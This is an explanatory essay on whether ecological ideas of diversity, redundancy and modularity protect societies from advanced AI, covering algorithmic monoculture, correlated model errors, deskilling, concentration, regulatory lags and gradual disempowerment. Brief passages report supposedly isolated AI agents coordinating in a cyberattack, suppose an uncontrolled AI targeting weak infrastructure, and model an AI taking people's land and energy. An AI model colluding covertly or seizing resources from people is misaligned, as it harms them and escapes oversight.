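In 2001, Holling counted foresight among the differences between human systems and ecosystems. He thought it could greatly reduce or even eliminate booms and busts in some systems. If traders expect copper to become scarce, for example, its price rises now, which encourages people to recycle it and find substitutes before supplies run short.

Holling also described people moving the adaptive cycle to another level. An entrepreneur can take a risk, fail and start again with little effect on the surrounding economy. In some traditional cultures, he wrote, a "wise person" absorbs this variability for the group. A society that does this well could avoid the large releases that the adaptive cycle predicts.

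Foresight weakens the analogy with ecosystems, but societies still need general resilience because people can't prepare specifically for events they haven't imagined. Foresight can also lead a whole society to make the same mistake if everyone trusts one forecast. A society that succeeds at suppressing small crises may also fall into a rigidity trap, in which it becomes too inflexible to adapt.

Forecasts about people can also change what people do. If a government announced that its banks were near a tipping point, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the collapse. A similar warning about a fishery might lead fishermen to agree to stop fishing and prevent a collapse. A lake behaves the same way whether or not an ecologist publishes a warning, so a signal that works in lakes could become useless in societies once people act on it.

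Levin and colleagues find evolution an instructive but limited guide. They recommend general measures as a first line of protection, to give people time to develop specific responses. They also call for deliberate action before an event, and for large-scale cooperation to reduce consequences that people would find unacceptable.

### Somebody chooses whose resilience counts

Suppose a flood ruins a valley where ten landowners rent fields to 1,000 tenant farmers. The landowners evict the tenants and buy machines, and within two years the valley produces as much grain as before. An ecologist who measured only the harvest would call the valley resilient, although most of its people have lost their homes.

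The geographers Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale argued in 2012 that resilience research often hides such cases. They thought that researchers who use ecological principles to explain social change overlook power and culture, and fail to ask for whom a system is resilient. Lennart Olsson and colleagues argued more broadly in 2015 that ideas such as equilibrium, self-organization and function fit badly with theories of society that focus on conflict and people's capacity to act. For example, saying that a police force's function is to keep order takes for granted whose order it should keep. They recommended using resilience alongside other theories, not as a framework that unites them all.

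Resilience researchers have accepted part of this criticism. The geographer Katrina Brown wrote in 2014 that the field had begun to pay more attention to social questions. The ecologist Brian Walker wrote in 2020 that resilience is neither good nor bad in itself, and that dictatorships can be very resilient. Walker's point answers the charge that the concept must favour the existing order, but it offers no way to choose between the landowners and the tenants.

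The same choice affects how historians interpret the ageing of states. The Resilience article quotes an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached three quarters of its theoretical maximum. If the empire's fall let more people keep what they grew, many of them may have gained options even though the state lost all of its own. A measure of how many futures a civilization keeps open therefore has to specify who can use the options, which an average across the population would hide.

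### An attacker looks for the weak point

Unlike a drought, an intelligent attacker can choose the least prepared town. Suppose a city has ten water plants. Nine each have a 5 percent chance of failing if struck, and the tenth has a 50 percent chance. An accident that strikes one plant at random causes a failure 9.5 percent of the time, while an attacker who knows which plant is weakest succeeds half the time. If the city cuts each stronger plant's chance of failure to 1 percent, the risk from an accident falls to 5.9 percent, but the risk from the attacker stays at 50 percent.

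Some networks similarly withstand random damage much better than targeted damage. In 2000, Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási simulated networks in which a few points have very many links, as some airports do. Removing 5 percent of the points at random barely changed the average number of links it took to get from one remaining point to another. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. An airline network that has coped with decades of bad weather may therefore still be easy to disable deliberately.

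Software diversity protects an organization against an attacker who has to shut down every office, but it can help one who needs only a single way in to steal secrets. Suppose the offices use ten different programs between them, each with an independent 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit. The chance that all ten are vulnerable is one in 10 billion, compared with one in ten if every office used the same program. But the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single program.

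Nature has adversaries as well as droughts, so the analogy with living things has some relevance to deliberate attacks on a society. Parasites evolve to exploit the most common hosts, which gives rare types an advantage, and immune systems have evolved under constant attack. But parasites improve by trial and error over generations, and most need some hosts to survive. A human attacker can study a city's plans, wait for the right moment and strike the main water plant and its backup together. An AI system outside human control might do the same.

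### More actors, more ways to fail

A polycentric system limits the harm from one bad decision by relying on many independent actors. This protection fails if any one actor can destroy the whole system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from acting, the world can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a destructive technology.

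Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If each person who is able to cause a catastrophe has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The risk is about 0.01 percent with 100 such people and 63 percent with a million. Not all of his scenarios require malice. In one, the climate is far more sensitive to emissions than it really is, and ordinary people cause the disaster by pursuing their own interests.

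The hypothesis doesn't say that such a technology is near, and Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved it. Critics can question several steps:

- **Ability.** Instructions may not be enough. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.
- **Defence.** Spreading a technology also spreads the means of protection. More laboratories that can design a virus may also mean more laboratories that can design a vaccine, although the vaccine may arrive too late.
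- **The remedy.** Bostrom considers much stronger preventive policing and global governance as ways to stabilize a vulnerable world. A government able to watch everyone could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make itself permanent.

The third objection matters most for optionality, and Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny. It counts against treating central control as the safe choice, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the threat could be real even if the remedy is terrible. A narrower approach is to restrict the materials and techniques that could let one actor cause a catastrophe, as governments already do with enriched uranium, and leave people free to experiment where others could survive their failures. That works only if the dangerous techniques are few and identifiable.

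This problem has no counterpart in the budworm forest. A single insect can't destroy the forest, so the ecologists who studied it never had to ask whether adding independent insects made the forest less safe.

### What carries over from ecology

Some of the mechanisms behind the three features don't depend on biology. A total fluctuates less when its parts are uncorrelated, backups with a shared weakness fail together, and a barrier contains damage that has to cross it. These claims apply to banks as well as to bees, if the analyst has identified the relevant links. Most of the calculations also assume that the disturbance isn't aimed at particular parts and that no part can destroy the whole.

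The historical patterns are more useful for raising questions than for making forecasts. A government could check whether its regions take longer to recover from floods or strikes than they did 20 years ago, and look for the cause if they do. It shouldn't forecast a collapse from slower recovery, or treat a state reaching 200 years old as a warning. Panarchy and the ageing of states can also suggest what to investigate, but neither predicts when a collapse will happen.

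Biologists can draw inferences from surviving lineages because many others died, but a single civilization has no such record and can't rely on selection to correct a fatal mistake. Having more independent actors doesn't always make a civilization safer either. Diversity, redundancy and modularity therefore have the same effects in societies as in living systems only for particular mechanisms and disturbances, which is too narrow a basis for a general score of how many futures remain open.

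## What advanced AI does to these features and to the time for adapting

The last premise of the argument from ecology is that diversity, redundancy and modularity still protect a society against the disturbances that advanced AI brings. AI could undermine this premise by weakening these features or by changing faster than people can adjust. It could also leave the features in place while people lose influence over them.

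### When everyone uses the same algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when no disaster strikes. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

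Suppose one candidate is outstanding. A firm's own evaluator ranks this person first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. When either is wrong, it ranks the candidate last.

| How the firms choose | Chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate |
|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 84% |
| One uses its own evaluator, the other the algorithm | 92% |
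| Both use the algorithm | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching from an evaluator to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the outstanding candidate from 42 to 56 percent if its rival uses an evaluator, and from 36 to 40 percent if its rival uses the algorithm. So both switch, and each ends up with a 40 percent chance instead of the original 42, because the second firm now repeats the first one's mistakes instead of catching them. The harm depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than an evaluator. If it were right 90 percent of the time, the firms would gain by sharing it.

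Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against a quick analogy with agriculture and reject the common fear that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however many algorithms the firms use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

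Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Besides repeating mistakes, a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidates over unfamiliar ones who might be better. This matters for optionality because a society that never tries unfamiliar people or ideas can't learn which would have worked. One algorithm that combined many different ones could do at least as well as they do separately, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

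### How alike AI models are

Using several AI models protects an organization from errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Adding a second provider may therefore give less protection as models improve.

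Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Two students who have never met may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and much of the apparent similarity disappeared or, for some pairs of models, reversed. But the adjustment can hide a real monoculture. If every model in a sample has the same weakness, the method will treat the questions they fail as difficult. OpenAI's models did not appear correlated when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, but the correlation emerged as models from other companies were added.

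AI models may well share biases in forecasting too, but the correlation reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) doesn't prove it. Spiro asked three older models from different companies to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated parts, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and Spiro concluded that they act as "a single oracle with noise". But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are independent. If half the outcomes are yes, and two forecasters independently pick numbers scattered around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86.

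*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. Software scored how close two answers were in meaning, with scores near 1 for nearly identical answers. Answers from different models to the same question had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

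Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Even allowing for this, the answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. A river also appeared in 90 percent of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original models, and in 80 percent of those from 15 newer ones.

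Neither study includes human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would be more varied. They might not be, because people have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid volunteers online, but discarded them because they suspected that most came from AI.

Today's models give similar answers, although the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. There is also little evidence about response diversity, which protects a society from a shock. How similarly models write, such as whether they choose the same metaphor, might not show whether they would fail in the same circumstances or for the same reason.

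### Human skill as a reserve

People who stay in practice at a job that an AI system does are a form of redundancy, because they can take over if the system stops working.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. With a drop of that size, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies during an AI outage.

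Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have contributed to the decline. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382, including those done with AI, in the later one, so the doctors may have been busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

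A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
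| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently once AI was removed than they had at the start. The estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 percent rise. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27 percent. The two studies counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The studies do not establish a loss of skill, but it remains a possibility that hospitals should check for.

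Even a doctor who has lost no skill may be a poor backup for an AI that influences what the doctor sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI gave them wrong suggestions, so they tended to fail in the same cases as the AI. A hospital can reduce this risk by having the reader record an opinion before seeing the AI's, although this takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

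### Many services on a few foundations

A system can also lose modularity without its users noticing. Suppose 100 hospitals each buy an AI assistant from a different company, but the companies build these assistants on three underlying models, which run in the data centres of two cloud providers.

| Layer | Shares | Effective number (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 1 percent each | 100 |
| Models | 50, 30 and 20 percent | 2.6 |
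| Cloud providers | 60 and 40 percent | 1.9 |

A fault at the larger cloud provider would stop 60 of the 100 assistants, although someone counting them would see 100 independent systems. A contract with a second model provider would help a hospital only if that provider had spare capacity. If the largest model failed and all its users switched, the other two would have to handle twice their usual load.

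Real markets have a similar structure. The market analyst Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in mid-2025. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe an AI industry dominated by a few models and datasets, and warn of path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude, which come from rival companies.

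A few large providers can afford better security than a hundred small ones, and each can correct a flaw for all its customers at once. Concentration may be safer against frequent small faults, as dense links between banks were against small losses. The danger is rare faults that affect every customer together.

AI systems may also be less separate from one another than their operators think. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated during a cyberattack that July.

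### Adaptation as a lag

People need time to notice a new capability, agree on a response and put it into practice. If a capability doubles every T months and the response takes L months, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

before the response takes effect. With a doubling time of 4 months, it grows 8-fold during a lag of 12 months and 64-fold during a lag of 24.

Several research groups have published doubling times for METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes with a given success rate. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, calculated that the horizon for a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability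 advancing?*

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 4.2 months | 7-fold | 52-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

The differences between the rows matter greatly for planning. The trends may not continue, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

All these figures measure task length, not harm, so a model that can work for eight hours instead of one is not eight times as dangerous. The extra hours may make no difference to a fraudster who needs only a convincing email, but they could be decisive for an attacker who needs a whole day to break into a network.

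Legal duties show how long the lags can be. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for many high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay to December 2027 is 16 months, long enough for four doublings at 4 months each, or 16-fold growth. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, in December 2025. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). At the same rate, that interval allows about 8-fold growth.

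A law can stay up to date as models improve. A rule that companies must pay for the damage their systems cause applies equally to weak and strong models, but a rule that lists particular tests or sets a numerical limit may need revision within a year.

Governments could act earlier, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Suppose it takes 6 months to gather evidence, 12 to pass a law and 6 to comply with it. With a doubling every 4 months, those 24 months allow 64-fold growth. Cutting evidence-gathering to 2 months reduces this to 32-fold, but most of the delay still comes from passing the law and complying with it.

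### The window before a capability spreads

At first, only the company that builds the most advanced model has its new capabilities. Other developers catch up, and eventually anyone can download a model with the same capabilities. In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner called this delay an adaptation buffer, because people can use it to prepare.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the most advanced ones by about three months on average. Suppose a new model can find flaws in old banking software that banks need nine months to replace. If criminals can download a similar model after three months, the banks are exposed for six months, whereas a twelve-month lag would let them finish three months early.

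A company can make better use of the time before downloadable models catch up with its own by giving defenders access first, so that banks, for example, can find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The average delay across many skills is a poor guide to any particular danger, because a downloadable model may match the leading one at writing essays within weeks but take much longer to match it in biology. Thieves can also end the delay overnight by stealing the leading model.

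The window also gives no protection from whoever has the capability first. A longer window gives banks more time to prepare for criminals, but it also gives one company or government more time with sole access to a powerful tool. If that company or government uses its sole access to secure permanent control, the extra time reduces everyone else's options.

### High scores and little choice

The changes described so far would show up as a drop in any accurate measure of diversity, redundancy or modularity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that such measures could miss entirely. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, a firm that keeps its human staff may lose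 to one that doesn't. The competition that removes spare capacity then also removes the need for people. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and while many competing firms and agencies remain.

The table follows an invented economy in which new AI-run industries grow up beside the old ones.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries' shares of output | 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent | Six equal shares | Ten equal shares |
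| Effective number of industries (*q* = 2) | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Output that depends on human work | 90% | 50% | 5% |

The diversity score triples. The scores for redundancy and modularity could also rise, since each industry could keep spare machines and trade little with the others. But a general strike would stop 90 percent of the economy at the start and only 5 percent at the end. If tax revenue follows the same shares, wage earners provide 90 percent of the government's money at first and 5 percent later, so the government ends up with much less to lose by ignoring them.

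People could still have influence without doing paid work. Pensioners, for example, vote and own property, and courts protect their rights. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the different kinds of influence support one another. For example, owners of AI companies could use their wealth to change the laws, and AI-written media could shape what voters want. The central disagreement is whether people would keep their voting rights if they no longer mattered economically.

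States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are an imperfect comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after following individual countries over much longer periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a change in who pays for them. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs their labour.

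Measuring people's influence directly would fill part of the gap. A statistical office could track the share of national income that goes to wages and the number of government decisions an official can still overturn. Neither figure measures diversity, redundancy or modularity, so an index of only those three features would need to add both figures.

### AI as a source of adaptive capacity

AI can also strengthen a society's ability to adapt. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the image-reading workload by 44 percent. The time saved is a general reserve if the hospital keeps its staff, who could use it for other patients or in an epidemic. If the hospital cuts 44 percent of the readers' posts instead, it saves money but has a smaller reserve than before.

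Access to a capable model doesn't guarantee that people benefit from it. Sánchez also reports a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 percent. As with savings and roads, an inventory of a country's AI would overstate its adaptive capacity if people don't know how to use the tools well.

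*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting what models can do will become harder as more developers become able to build them, so society also has to reduce the harm a capability causes once it has spread. The paper describes three ways to intervene. A government facing AI-written fraud, for example, could deter people from attempting it, help banks block suspicious payments, and make sure victims get their money back. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is one attempt to measure how ready a country is to do this.

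This approach suits harms that people can survive and learn from. It works less well against harms that are permanent or that kill most of the people who would adapt. For those cases, Bernardi and colleagues still see a need to limit the AI capability itself.

### Defensive technology and coordinated slowing

Two strategies follow from the idea that adaptation lags behind capability. One speeds up the defences, and the other slows down the capability.

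Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, proposed the defensive strategy in 2023 and called it d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". He wants to develop technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to spread them widely so that nobody has to trust a central authority. This resembles modularity and redundancy in an ecosystem. If every town can filter its own air, a failure in one town leaves the others protected.

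Decentralized defence assumes that defenders can beat attackers in the areas that matter most. Software is promising, because owners can search their own programs for flaws before attackers do. Biology is harder, because a new virus may spread in weeks while a vaccine takes months. The strategy also assumes that people will buy protection before they need it, and that no single actor can cause irreversible damage. This last assumption may be false if the vulnerable world hypothesis is right.

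Coordinated slowing, which MacAskill proposes for the intelligence explosion, gives people more time. If governments or companies could raise a capability's doubling time from 4 months to 8, it would grow 2.8-fold during a 12-month lag instead of 8-fold. One company acting alone can do much less. If it leads its rivals by three months, it can pause for only three months before they catch up, and the most advanced capability available then grows as fast as before.

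Slowing AI development therefore depends on all the leading developers taking part and being able to check one another's compliance, and on people using the time. A year's delay helps banks only if they use it to replace their software. Whoever enforces the agreement also needs power over developers, which an ambitious government might keep or abuse.

The strategies can conflict. Five large developers are easier to monitor than five thousand small ones, so slowing benefits from the concentration that decentralized defence tries to avoid. But slowing can also help decentralized defence by giving defenders more time to build. Buterin himself suggested in 2025 that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He considered this a last resort, but it would require a form of central control over the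 hardware.

### Would an advanced AI preserve diversity?

Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would protect human diversity for its own reasons. They argue that it could not predict which knowledge or resources it would need in the distant future, and that destroying other minds would be a strategic mistake because they might discover something it would have missed. On this view, an AI with almost any goal would keep many futures open, so people would not need to agree on the right values to give it.

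Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to keep its own options open, and it may do so by taking options from others. A company unsure of future demand might give itself more choices by buying all the land around its factory, leaving its neighbours with fewer.

Whether an AI has reason to preserve people also depends on what else it could do with the resources they use. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance that it will someday need something only a living human society could produce, and that this would be worth 1,000 units to it. Keeping the society is then worth 10 units as insurance. If the AI could gain 50 units by using people's land and energy for another project, it has a reason to take that land and energy. It might also give up 1 unit to store human books, genomes and designs, and so keep 8 of the 10 units of insurance value. This archive would preserve much of the information that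 made people useful but leave people no choices. Other AI systems could also supply new ideas using fewer resources than people do.

With different numbers, preservation would be the better choice, and an AI that knew little about the world might be wise to avoid irreversible actions for a while. This protection would weaken as the AI learned more. It would also depend on people staying useful, a condition that gradual disempowerment removes.

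Another kind of uncertainty, about what people want, gives them more control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that aims to do what a person prefers but is unsure what that is. The robot has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision gives it information about those preferences. The result depends on the person choosing reasonably well and on designers giving the robot the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, since uncertainty about the future would not supply that goal.
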